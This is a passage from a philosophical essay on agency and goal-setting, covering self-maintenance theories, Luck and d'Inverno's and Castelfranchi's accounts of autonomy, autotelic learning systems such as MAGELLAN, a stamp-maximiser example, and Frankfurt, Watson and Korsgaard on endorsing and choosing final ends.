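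### Flames, storms and kittens

A candle flame also keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the hot air rising from it draws in oxygen. If self-maintenance is enough for agency, the flame seems to be an agent.

Tomczyk mentions Howard Pattee's reply that a system acts only if it can select between alternatives. This needs more explanation, because a bacterium's tumbles follow from its chemistry just as a flame's flickering follows from physics. Barandiaran answers more specifically for a similar case, the tornado. Its molecules all contribute in the same way, while A, B, C and M in the protocell have different roles. The tornado also can't do anything to keep itself going when the weather changes. A flame likewise does nothing to get more wax when it runs short. So flames and tornadoes maintain themselves for a while but don't regulate the conditions they depend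 on.

Barandiaran accepts that there are intermediate cases. A large thunderstorm has different parts that all help to sustain it, though it doesn't last long and can adapt only a little. The definition thus leaves unclear exactly where agency begins, which seems tolerable, since it is also unclear exactly when chemistry became life.

Fred Cummins objected to the verdict on the kitten. If an observer treats mother and kitten as one system, the movement that warms the kitten comes from inside it, and the pair seems to meet all three conditions. Tomczyk takes this to show that the boundary partly depends on the observer's perspective. But Barandiaran and colleagues could reply that the mother doesn't depend on the kitten, so the two don't sustain each other as the parts of a cell do.

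### Acting against one's own survival

The mother cat poses a separate problem for the theory, because warming her kittens uses her energy and does nothing to keep her alive, yet it is hard to deny that she is acting. Animals take much greater risks for their young. Some defenders of the theory answer that parents and offspring belong to one self-maintaining organisation that outlasts any individual. This accounts for reproduction, but it weakens the reply to Cummins. If cat and kitten are one organisation when we explain why she warms it, he could fairly ask why they aren't one agent.

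Human goals are even harder to reconcile with the idea that an agent's goals must serve its survival. Tomczyk cites writing a book, watching a film and voting, none of which directly helps a person survive. Such activities might help indirectly, for instance if a writer gets paid, but a hunger strike that ends in death doesn't help the striker survive even indirectly.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer, which is that an agent can maintain something other than its body. Their full definition requires only that an agent's regulation help to maintain "some of the processes" that make it up. These could be chemical reactions, but they could also be patterns of brain activity or social habits. The extension of this idea to perception and movement is called sensorimotor autonomy. A habit can sustain itself, much as a cell does, by recreating the conditions for its own repetition.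 For the woman who smokes every morning, each cigarette helps to keep up the craving that leads to the next one, so the habit survives even though it damages her lungs.

Egbert (2018), in *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, applied the definition to a computer model of such habits. A simple simulated robot has a controller that records how its sensors and motors change. When the robot is in a similar situation again, the record pushes it to do what it did before. Each part of the record fades unless the robot's behaviour keeps returning to it. A pattern of behaviour that causes its own repetition can therefore last, while others die out.

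Suppose the robot has formed a habit of driving back and forth past a lamp. If somebody takes the lamp away, the usual sensor readings stop and the habit may fade, though the robot is undamaged. The habit and the robot therefore need different conditions to survive. Egbert argues that certain structures in the simulation qualify as autonomous individuals and can adapt to changes in their environment in ways that help them persist. He compares this adaptation with bacterial swimming, both when it depends on metabolism and when it doesn't.

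The model shows that the definition can apply to something without a metabolism, but it also makes it less clear who the agent is. In the simulation, the candidates are patterns of behaviour, not the robot that carries them out. By the same reasoning, the goal of smoking might belong more to the smoker's habit than to the smoker. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to contain several overlapping levels of autonomy, such as the metabolic, the neural and the social. This allows for a conflict between the habit and the body, but it doesn't settle which one's goals count as the smoker's own.

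A single act is also hard to explain by habit. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade has presumably never done it before. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for socially constructed identities, so one could say that he is maintaining his identity as a loyal comrade. But the more "self-maintenance" is broadened to include whatever a person cares about, the less it resembles the chemical process that made the bacterium a clear case.

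### Could a machine qualify?

Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions, but not necessary. Tomczyk goes further and argues that a person together with a smartphone, or an organised group of people, can meet the conditions for agency even though the whole is not a living thing. She concedes that both examples depend crucially on the people, so neither shows that a system with no living parts could be an agent, though she doesn't rule that out.

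A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low is a harder case than the thermostat, because the definition, read literally, might cover it. Charging lets the robot drive, driving gets it to the dock, and docking lets it charge. If one of these stopped, the others soon would too.

Barandiaran and colleagues could object that a part that follows a fixed rule, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts as an outside constraint on it. "Go back at 15% battery" looks like such a rule. But the bacterium whose sensors alone control its flagella also follows a fixed rule, so this objection would exclude some bacteria as well as the robot. A more convincing difference is that the robot can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and work again once somebody charges it, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy may cease to exist.

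Barandiaran also points out that machines such as robots need people to design them and keep them in existence. (*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to large language models and concludes that they are not autonomous agents.) Dependence on people for upkeep clearly matters on this view, because the machine isn't maintaining itself. Having had a designer seems to matter less. Barandiaran and colleagues hope that researchers will one day synthesise agents, and a working cell built from scratch in a laboratory would meet their conditions as well as any bacterium. Even if its makers had decided that it should run on sugar, the cell would still need sugar for its own survival.

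## What does it take for a system to set its own goals?

The cell from the laboratory couldn't decide to pursue something other than sugar. Some computer scientists and philosophers think the ability to set new goals matters more than the need to survive. Some of them think a system must have this ability to be an agent, while others call many things agents and reserve the word "autonomous" for those that set goals.

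### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, take the more generous view. They sort everything in the world into nested groups: all things are objects, some objects are agents, and some agents are autonomous. They write their definitions in Z, a notation for specifying software that uses set theory. In words, the definitions are:

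- An object is a set of attributes (features that something could perceive) together with a set of actions (events that change the environment).
- An agent is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, where a motivation is any desire or preference that can lead it to generate or adopt goals and that affects how its pursuit of them turns out.

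They use a robot to illustrate all three levels. Without power, it is only an object. It is blue, upright and large, and it can't do much except hold things up or weigh them down. With power but no goal, it could at best move about at random, so it is still an object. If its goal is to rivet a panel onto a hull, it is an agent, even if that goal is only implicit in its design.

To be autonomous, the robot needs motivations. Suppose it works on a car production line and has three: achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). Normally it generates the goal of attaching the next tyre. When its battery runs low, it may replace that goal with recharging, and if it is about to overheat, it may generate the goal of pausing. Luck and d'Inverno call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes these goals on it.

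Luck and d'Inverno require far less for agency than for setting one's own goals. They start from the dictionary's second sense of "agent", one who acts for another, and don't require an agent to be intelligent or to perceive anything. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's purpose. It is also an agent if she turns it upside down on a stack of papers to keep them in place. When it is of no use to anyone, it is just an object again. Similarly, a rock is an agent while somebody hammers in tent pegs with it. In their view, the cup satisfies a goal but doesn't possess one.

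So anything usable for somebody's goal is an agent, and an agent that sets its own goals is autonomous. The cup would fail Dennett's test for the same reason as his lectern, since assuming it wants to store coffee doesn't help us predict anything new. But its agency doesn't depend on the observer the way a description can. In another of their examples, a waiter has to decide whether to clear away a half-full cup of lemon tea. If he decides it is unwanted, he may be wrong, because the customer may still want it.

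### How a motivation produces a goal

A cup gets its goal from the person who uses it. That person may have got the goal from an employer, who got it from a customer, but the chain has to end somewhere. Luck and d'Inverno argue that it can end only with agents that generate their own goals, and that motivations make this possible. Greed, for instance, can give someone a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank, even though greed isn't itself a goal, because it isn't a state of affairs that anyone could bring about.

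They fill in the mechanism in a second paper. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, give every autonomous agent a store of goals that it knows about. They also give it a function, which we can call e(M, G, S), that returns a number for how much achieving a new set of goals S would do for its motivations M, given the goals G that it already has. The agent finds the set S with the highest value and adds it to its goals:

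G′ = G ∪ S.

Suppose that the tyre robot knows three goals. With a full battery, fitting the next tyre might score 5, recharging 0 and pausing −1, so the robot fits the tyre. With a nearly empty battery, recharging might score 9, and the robot goes to its charger. (The formula only adds goals, so a working version would also need a rule for dropping the tyre.)

"Generating" a goal therefore means picking it from a list. Somebody had to write the list and choose the motivations, presumably the car maker in this robot's case. The robot's "achievement" motivation consists of fixing tyres onto cars, so it looks very much like the factory's own goal, renamed. Its "hunger" motivation is also a problem, because Luck and d'Inverno insist that a motivation isn't a describable state of the environment, and a charged battery is close to being one.

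A better reason to call the robot autonomous is that it weighs several motivations against each other and changes what it is doing without being told to. But a robot vacuum cleaner does the same when it stops cleaning and returns to its dock. If the vacuum counts as autonomous, then autonomy in this sense is almost as easy to achieve as agency.

### Whose goal is it now?

In the same paper, Luck and d'Inverno describe how the way a goal passes from one thing to another depends on what receives it. Giving an unused cup a goal doesn't require its consent. When somebody pours coffee into it, the cup becomes an agent for storing coffee.

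If the cup is already holding down a colleague's papers, the coffee drinker has to consider the colleague. He could persuade her to give up the cup, find a way to use it for both purposes, or just take it. If he takes it, the cup briefly becomes an object again and then a different agent. The cup has no motivations, so it plays no part in the decision. Luck and d'Inverno call such agents server-agents.

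An autonomous agent takes on somebody else's goal only if doing so serves its own motivations. The formal version requires that no other set of goals in its store would score higher. This makes favours rare, because a man who would like to help his neighbour move house, but would slightly prefer to stay in and read, will always stay in. Favours are still possible, since his motivations could include kindness.

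The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi put the same idea at the centre of his theory of autonomy. *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (Castelfranchi, 1995) distinguishes executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from motivational autonomy, having goals of one's own. He later also calls the second kind goal autonomy, and in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (Castelfranchi, 2011) he regards it as the true or complete form of autonomy.

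Having goals of one's own doesn't mean that one has to invent them all. A taxi driver takes a passenger to the airport because she believes that he wants to go there. In Castelfranchi's terms, she has adopted his goal, and her reasons form a chain:

1. She wants to earn money. This is her motive.
2. She therefore wants the passenger to get what he wants.
3. He wants to be at the airport, so she wants him to be there too.
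4. She intends to drive him there.

A driver gets the goal of going to the airport from her passenger. If he changes his mind, she drops the goal, because she had it only as long as she believed that he did. But she has her own reason for driving him, which is that she needs money. If she stops needing it, she may not take the job at all.

Orders work similarly. Someone who can disobey needs a motive for obeying, even if it is only fear of losing her job. Castelfranchi doesn't call it adoption when a designer writes a goal into a system that has no choice about it. A driverless taxi might have as much freedom over the route as a human driver, but it wouldn't have a motive for accepting the fare.

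The motive for adopting someone else's goal can be selfish, but it needn't be. Adam Smith's butcher provides other people's dinners for his own profit, while two people carrying a sofa help each other because they share a goal. Castelfranchi allows that, in rare cases, people adopt another person's goal with no further advantage in mind. So the woman who became a doctor because her parents wanted it could have had goal autonomy all along, if she had her own reason to go along with them, such as wanting to make them happy.

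Luck and d'Inverno think a thing either has autonomy or doesn't, whatever the context. Castelfranchi thinks autonomy is always relative to whom one is autonomous from, for which goal, and in what situation. A teenager may be free of her parents' control over her clothes but not her bedtime, and may lose her freedom over clothes on a wedding day. In *Founding Autonomy*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004) add that joining an organisation limits a member's autonomy but can also increase it, by giving her powers and resources. The two views seem compatible, since the teenager either has motivations or doesn't, while her freedom to act on them varies.

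### Forming new goals as the threshold for agency

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply a much stricter standard, under which an agent must be able to develop new goals. A system that only pursues the goals it started with may be autonomous, in the sense that it can run by itself, but they don't consider it an agent.

They take the idea that things can be up to an agent from Steward's book *A Metaphysics for Freedom*. For her, what is up to an animal is what it does next, though its body and circumstances often leave it few real options. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil borrow this picture without taking a position on her claim about determinism. They also leave aside how anything comes to be up to an agent, and describe what limits it instead. The limits have three sources:

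- the agent's accessible history, which is what this particular individual has learned and achieved;
- its adaptive repertoire, the set of ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, including new ways that it picks up;
- its external environment, meaning everything that isn't part of the agent.

Each of these affects the others. People's thumbs let them use tools, so they could add writing to their repertoire, and writing lets them draw on other people's histories as well as their own. Bees can tell each other where to find pollen, but their smaller repertoire limits how much else they can share.

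Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think an agent's own history has to affect what it does, which rules out the bacterium, the case that Barandiaran and colleagues found clearest. They think a single-celled organism's reaction to something like light depends only on what kind of organism it is, not on what has happened to it. With a cat, knowing about cats in general gives one a good idea of what it might do, but not an exact prediction, because nobody knows everything that this cat has been through. They call this "indeterminate determinability", a phrase from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. But nobody can predict a storm exactly either, and a storm doesn't choose what it does, so indeterminate determinability by itself shows little about agency.

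Every self-driven system starts out pursuing goals that a designer or evolution has given it. To be an agent, it must also develop further goals while it pursues those. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to get it by cracking things open with a stone. It can then start trying to crack open all kinds of objects, including ones it has never seen another monkey open. Some octopuses have learned that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish, so they might begin their next hunt by looking for those fish.

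These new goals may only be subgoals. If the monkey cracks open a strange pod because there might be food inside, opening the pod still serves its original goal. The octopus presumably looks for fish only because they help it catch prey. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't require the new goals to be final goals.

One could find out by removing what the goal is for, as Kenton and colleagues do with their mouse and its cheese. Suppose the monkey is well fed and has learned that a certain kind of pod is always empty. If it keeps cracking those pods open anyway, that is some evidence that opening them has become a goal in itself. Castelfranchi includes such changes "from means to end" among the ways of acquiring new final goals. They are familiar in people too, as when someone takes up running to lose weight and is still running ten years after she stopped caring about her weight.

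If subgoals count as new goals, the threshold is fairly low. A program that breaks a puzzle into parts forms subgoals, and the only reason to exclude it would be that its subgoals don't depend on what has happened to that copy of the program. A program that kept notes on earlier puzzles and used them to choose its subgoals might qualify.

If only final goals count, the threshold excludes most software, but it also becomes hard to show that an octopus is an agent. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil use higher animals as their standard examples of agents and describe the octopus's search for fish as a new goal, so they seem to need the looser reading, in which other goals count too. But on that reading, agents differ from other systems mainly in learning as individuals, and much less in choosing their final goals.

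### How to build a system that picks its own goals

In reinforcement learning, a designer normally decides what earns a reward. Some researchers instead build "autotelic" learners, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", which practise goals they set themselves. Such a learner needs a reason to pick one goal over another. Researchers supply one through intrinsic motivation, a reward that doesn't depend on any outside task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts these rewards into curiosity, entropy and competency, which roughly mean seeking surprises, seeking variety and gaining skills.

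Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, use learning progress, which is how fast the learner's chance of reaching a goal is changing. Their learner repeats five steps:

1. It picks a goal, such as "grow lion".
2. It tries to reach the goal within a limited number of moves.
3. It gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training on these rewards adjusts its policy.
4. It updates its estimate of how likely it is to succeed at this goal. Because a language model produces the estimates, those for goals with similar descriptions shift as well.
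5. It compares the new estimate for each goal with an older one. The bigger the difference, the more often it will pick that goal.

If C(g) is the estimated chance of success at goal g, then

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|.

Suppose that the learner's estimate for picking up a plant has risen from 0.95 to 0.96, its estimate for growing a plant has risen from 0.20 to 0.50, and its estimate for growing a lion has stayed at 0. Under this formula, the learner will choose to grow a plant thirty times as often as it chooses to pick one up, and it will never choose to grow a lion. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so the learner also returns to skills it is forgetting. It makes all of its choices at random at first, and a fifth of them later on. Without these random choices, it might never discover that it had become able to grow lions.

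Gaven and colleagues tested this on a small language model in Little-Zoo, a world described entirely in text, with plants, animals and furniture. Some goals depend on others. Nobody can grow a lion where there is no water, for example, because without water there are no plants. They gave the learner 25,000 goals, in the following proportions:

| Type of goal | Share | Number of goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
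| Impossible with the objects available | 80% | 20,000 |
| Pick something up | 16% | 4,000 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 800 |
| Grow a plant-eating animal | 0.7% | 175 |
| Grow a meat-eating animal | 0.1% | 25 |

The learner had 500,000 attempts. If it had chosen goals at random, it would have spent about 400,000 attempts on impossible goals and only about 500 on growing meat-eaters. When it used its estimates of progress, it succeeded at least 90% of the time on every type of possible goal. No other method did this without people sorting the goals into groups beforehand. A version that kept a separate record for each goal, and so couldn't learn about one goal from another, never mastered growing meat-eaters. A version given human-made groups learned faster than *MAGELLAN* because it could quickly dismiss all the impossible goals together.

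Gaven and colleagues' learner is close to a working version of Luck and d'Inverno's scheme, thirty years later. Its 25,000 goals are the store, learning progress is the motivation, and the estimate of progress serves as the function that scores goals. Like the earlier scheme, it chooses and solves goals but does not invent them. Gaven and colleagues describe people as autotelic because they do all three. The researchers wrote the learner's list of goals and the test for whether a goal such as growing a lion has been met.

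Whether growing a lion is a final goal for the learner depends on which part of the learner we consider. The policy earns a reward for growing a lion but none for making progress, so training pushes it to grow lions even after it has stopped improving. The part that picks goals mostly stops choosing lions once the success rate levels off. The system as a whole grows lions only as a way of getting better at things, an aim its designers chose.

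*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen copies of a coding assistant each spent thirty hours on a separate copy of a simulated island, with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and no task. One built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes, and then set out to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. Another spent almost an hour spelling out its name. After the thirty hours, these copies generally did better than copies new to the island at tasks such as building a tall tower, although nobody had trained them for these tasks.

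The goals on the island were new, but the starting instructions described the assistant as curious, easily bored and keen to explore, so the experimenters had still given it something like a motivation, in words instead of a formula. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that intrinsic motivation makes learners less dependent on outside standards, but that nobody has yet built a system whose norms come from its own organisation, as a cell's do on the self-maintenance view.

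### A ladder of goal-setting

The accounts are easier to compare if we separate four things that a system might settle for itself.

| What the system settles | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The means to a given goal | A satnav that works out a route to the address its driver types in |
| Subgoals | An octopus that looks for fish to hunt with |
| New goals, from fixed motivations | A learner that practises growing lions because it is improving |
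| The motivations themselves | A person who decides that she should care less about money |

Luck and d'Inverno count even a cup as an agent, though it chooses neither means nor goals, and they reserve autonomy for systems that generate goals from motivations. Castelfranchi's executive autonomy covers the choice of means and subgoals. His goal autonomy has the same threshold as Luck and d'Inverno's autonomy, because he accepts that evolution or a designer may have provided the motives from which a system generates its goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil make "new goals" a requirement for agency itself, which means choosing subgoals on the looser reading and generating new final goals on the stricter one.

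The definitions from earlier sections require very little goal-setting. Dennett doesn't require a system to determine its goals or its means, and Kenton and colleagues require only that it change its means when its actions have different effects. On the self-maintenance view, the bacterium determines at most its means, although its goals are its own in a way that the tyre robot's aren't. A system can therefore be high on the ladder and still work entirely for somebody else.

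Steward's view doesn't fit neatly on a scale of goal-setting, because she ties agency to settling what happens. A cat that scratches the couch out of habit does settle what happens, so she counts it as an agent even though it hasn't set itself a new goal. On her view, a machine that constantly produced subgoals wouldn't be an agent if earlier events had already settled every one of them.

The hardest distinction to draw is between choosing a subgoal and generating a goal from a motivation, because one could describe robbing a bank as a subgoal of satisfying greed. Luck and d'Inverno would reply that greed doesn't specify any outcome. That reply works well for curiosity, which an agent could satisfy by growing a lion or spelling its name in cubes, but badly for the tyre robot's hunger, which only recharging will satisfy. The distinction seems to depend on how many different outcomes would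 satisfy the motivation, so it is a matter of degree.

Some philosophers think that setting one's own goals takes more than deriving new goals from existing motivations. According to *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), people in AI and robotics usually call a machine autonomous if it works towards a fixed goal without human guidance. Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to "give oneself the law", that is, to decide for oneself what one's goal or principle of action will be. This is the most demanding form of goal-setting, at least if the decision isn't just a way of satisfying some fixed motivation.

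A system can revise its goals without revising the standard by which it chooses them, so it is easy to overstate its ability to set its own goals. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) describes agentic AI as capable of evaluating and revising its own goals. But a system that gives up on one plan and tries another has revised only a subgoal, and the Little-Zoo learner keeps the same standard each time it changes its current goal from plants to lions.

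A motivation can also change without anyone revising it. Luck and d'Inverno allow an autonomous agent's motivations to change in response to its environment, and a faulty sensor could make the tyre robot "hungry" all day. The woman who decides to care less about money, however, does so for a reason, perhaps because she has noticed that she never sees her children. That reason depends on something else she already cares about, and whether she could have chosen that too remains an open question.

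## Does anyone choose their final goals?

The woman who decided to care less about money judged her ambition by how much she cared about her children. Perhaps she chose to care about them too. She might once have asked herself whether she wanted a family, and decided she did because she valued being close to other people. But then we can ask whether she chose to value closeness.

Anyone who chooses a final goal for a reason needs a standard that makes it look better than the alternatives. If she also chose that standard, she must have used another standard to choose it, and so on. But she has made only a finite number of choices, so she must have made the first one by a standard she hadn't chosen.

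A person could choose a final goal by tossing a coin instead of applying a standard. But a goal that came from a coin toss seems no more her own than one that came from her parents, and she would still need a reason to use a coin toss.

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. They take the end for granted and work out how to reach it. A doctor can wonder whether to give up medicine, but then she judges healing by some other end, such as having a useful life, and takes that end for granted.

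The philosopher Galen Strawson, in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives a modern argument with the same structure. It concerns moral responsibility, not agency:

1. Nothing can be the cause of itself.
2. To be truly responsible for what she does, a person would have to be the cause of herself, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
3. So nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

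The regress arises from the second premise. As Kelsey explains in *Freedom and Forfeiture*, Strawson thinks a person would have to be responsible for her reasons for acting, which would require an earlier decision for which she was also responsible, and so on without end. Strawson says it makes no difference whether determinism is true. If the woman came to love her children by pure chance, she still didn't choose to love them.

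In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman finds the argument unpersuasive because common sense partly supports and partly contradicts its second premise. A similar premise about agency would be even harder to believe. Few people would conclude that a woman isn't acting when she cooks dinner just because she didn't create herself.

### A stamp maximiser considers coins

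The same difficulty appears in decision theory, the mathematical study of how to choose between actions. Gary Watson (1982) describes the usual method in *Free Will*, a collection of essays he edited. One starts with a number for how good each outcome would be, weights it by how likely an action is to produce that outcome, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total. The calculation works whatever the starting numbers are, so no one can use it to choose them.

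Suppose a maximiser's utility function is the number of stamps it will own. It can change its goal to collecting coins, and it knows what would happen if it did and if it didn't.

| Decision | Stamps | Coins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the goal of collecting stamps | 100 | 0 |
| Adopt the goal of collecting coins | 5 | 200 |

It keeps its goal, because 100 stamps are better than 5. It can work out that it would score 200 by the coin collector's utility function and only 0 if it stayed as it is. But that would be a reason to switch only if it already valued coins. In general, a maximiser adopts whichever goal g gives the highest value of

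E[U_now | adopt g],

where U_now is the utility function that it has before the change and E stands for the expected value.

If the maximiser had a broader standard, such as one point for every stamp or coin, it would switch, since 205 points is more than 100. But its final goal would then have been to have a large collection all along, rather than stamps in particular, and switching wouldn't change that goal.

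Even the original maximiser would adopt coins as its goal if this brought it enough stamps. Suppose a rich eccentric offers it 1,000 stamps on condition that it stops caring about stamps. By its present standard, 1,000 stamps are better than 100, so it accepts. Afterwards it collects coins for their own sake, and would swap all 1,000 stamps for a single coin. The maximiser has chosen a new final goal, and for a good reason. So it is possible to choose a final goal, even though the regress shows that nobody chooses all the standards by which they choose.

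### Choosing something to live for

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that people can choose their final ends. In his example, a teenager named Kate wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on becoming a surgeon, and later pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her original goal of having a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by acquiring another end.

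Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it, so surgery need not be only a means to a career for Kate, even if she chose it in order to have one. An academic might cultivate a love of writing because it will help her get a job, and still love writing after she retires.

Kate's teenage goal of settling on a career also disappears once she has achieved it, but she is no less interested in surgery afterward. If she were a surgeon only for the prestige, by contrast, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped wanting prestige.

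Schmidtz thinks that behind goals like finding a career or a spouse there is a more general one, to find something to live for. Some ends serve that goal better than others. Kate also enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the satisfaction of being good at something. An end can also be too easy to achieve. People who build model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble. A chess grandmaster has something to live for, but he might find chess supremely important partly because his devotion to it has destroyed his ability to care about anything else, which perhaps leaves him with less to live for than he could have had.

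Sometimes no option is clearly best, and Schmidtz thinks it can then be rational just to pick one and hope to grow into it. People do the same when they buy a car once looking for a better one has become too much trouble.

Schmidtz accepts that all this starts from goals that nobody chose, such as surviving and being good at what one does. He quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argues that a person can't ask how she should live unless she already cares about some things. But Schmidtz compares these goals to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, not to the foundations of a house. People start out wanting to survive, and those who find things to live for want this more. They also need to survive to pursue those things. Survival and the other goals then support each other, and none of them is simply given.

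This circle is less impressive than it looks, because someone who had found a cult to live for could complete it too, and it doesn't change how the process began. Schmidtz argues more convincingly that the beginning may not matter much. Kate's career may have started with a teenager's worry about having nothing to do, but the worry has gone and the career no longer depends on it.

Richardson (1994) also argues that people can determine their final ends rationally. His method, based on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, is to make a vague end more specific in the way that best fits one's other ends. For example, a man who wants to be a good father might decide that this means coming home for dinner rather than earning more, because he also values conversation and dislikes his job. He has deliberated about an end, which Aristotle's remark seems to rule out. But he used his other ends as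 the standard, so the method doesn't escape the regress either.

### Endorsing a desire instead of choosing it

If everyone starts from something they didn't choose, perhaps what matters is how they now feel about it. Frankfurt developed this idea in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which Watson includes in his collection.

Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A doctor who treats drug addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He calls this a second-order volition and illustrates it with three addicts who all have the same irresistible craving.

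| Addict | Which desire does he want to act on? | Does he act on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwilling | The desire to stay off the drug | No |
| Willing | The desire for the drug | Yes |
| Wanton | He has no preference | The question doesn't arise |

The wanton may be intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug. He may also have some desire to avoid it, but he doesn't care which desire wins. Frankfurt thinks that all non-human animals with desires, very young children, and perhaps some adults are wantons.

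The willing addict is the most relevant to the regress. His craving would make him take the drug whatever he thought about it, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free. But the addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to strengthen the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt therefore says the addict has made the craving his own and takes the drug of his own free will. He may be responsible for taking it even if somebody else deliberately made him an addict. Similarly, the woman's love for her children can be fully hers simply because she wants it to guide what she does, although she never chose it and couldn't get rid of it.

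Watson doubts that this is enough. He asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to be content with their place, might endorse their desires too. He admits that his own theory has the same problem. If conditioning makes a goal less a person's own, we also have to ask where her endorsement came from, which brings the regress back.

### Can endorsement stop the regress?

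Watson's more basic objection is that a second-order volition is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should count as the person's own view. When the unwilling addict wants his craving to lose, this adds one more desire to the struggle. He could be indifferent to whether that desire wins, which would make him a wanton one level up. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but the same question would arise about it.

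Frankfurt anticipated this objection. He accepts that there is no limit in theory to the number of levels, but thinks a person can stop at one without being arbitrary. Suppose a man wants, without reservation, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If someone asks whether he wants to want this, he can properly answer that the question doesn't arise, because his commitment has already settled it.

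Watson objects that if a decisive commitment only means that the man refuses to consider any more levels, stopping there is still arbitrary. If it means more than that, the commitment itself keeps the stopping point from being arbitrary, and the levels of desire don't help. People could then commit themselves directly to a course of action. Watson thinks they usually do this, since they mostly ask which action is most worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to win.

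He distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, without thinking that doing so would be good in any way. Roughly, a person's values are the principles and ends she would put forward, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good and defensible life. She can reject any of them, but only from the standpoint of others she keeps. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint left from which to judge anything.

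Watson seems right that adding levels of desire doesn't help. But he keeps the more important part of Frankfurt's view, that a goal can belong to someone because of its place in her outlook now, whatever its origin. This also explains why the regress can seem more troubling than it is. There is no position outside all of one's values from which to choose them, but a person can still examine any one of her values in light of the rest, and over a lifetime she might change most of them.

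### Korsgaard on making oneself an agent

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard ties human action to reflective endorsement. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, so in her view acting on a desire is fully their own action only if they have first endorsed it. *Korsgaard's Constitutivism Reframed* (Berdini, 2017) describes this as a theory of authorship. Korsgaard says that she is the agent who acts on a desire, not "the mere location of a causally effective desire".

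Korsgaard also holds that the function of action is self-constitution, meaning that a person makes herself into an agent by acting. If so, she needn't have a complete self before she chooses her goals. Strawson could object that nothing can be the cause of itself, but Korsgaard's view doesn't require anything to come from nothing. A cell keeps making itself out of materials it didn't make, and a person could similarly make herself by accepting some of the desires she finds in herself and rejecting others.

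Berdini argues that Korsgaard's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for some real cases of agency, including what philosophers call disorders of agency. For example, an unwilling addict might spend an afternoon finding a dealer, haggling over the price and inventing an excuse for his family, all to satisfy a desire he hates. These still seem to be things he does, rather than things that happen to him. Endorsement therefore seems to explain wholehearted action better than it explains action in general.

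### Frankfurt's spider

Frankfurt doesn't require endorsement for agency either. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), he tries to explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to him, and he finds the same difference in spiders. A spider walking along the ground is moving its legs. If a boy tied strings to the legs and pulled them in the same pattern, the spider wouldn't be moving them. Frankfurt concludes that an explanation of action can't rely on abilities that spiders lack.

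*Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of philosophy lecture notes, presents the spider as an objection to Donald Davidson's view that intention is what makes something an action. It then asks whether we can be sure that spiders don't have intentions. If they do, Davidson's view may survive. The objection would still apply to the view that agents must endorse their desires, because a spider could intend to catch a fly without having any opinion about its desire for flies.

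Frankfurt holds that a person must have second-order volitions but an agent need not, since a wanton, which lacks them, can still act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, including involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity like the spider's, and intentional action. Acting on a desire one identifies with is more sophisticated still. Someone who says that real agents endorse their goals and someone who says that spiders are agents may therefore be describing different levels. They disagree only if both claim to describe what all agents have in common.

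### How much choice can a definition require?

A definition of agency that excluded everyone would be useless, so the regress limits how much choice a definition can require. Possible requirements range from very strict to very weak.

| To be an agent, a system must | Who or what would fail |
| --- | --- |
| Have chosen every standard by which it chooses | Everyone |
| Have chosen all its final goals | Probably everyone, since people don't choose to want to survive |
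| Have chosen at least one final goal | Anyone who has only ever pursued final goals that they didn't choose |
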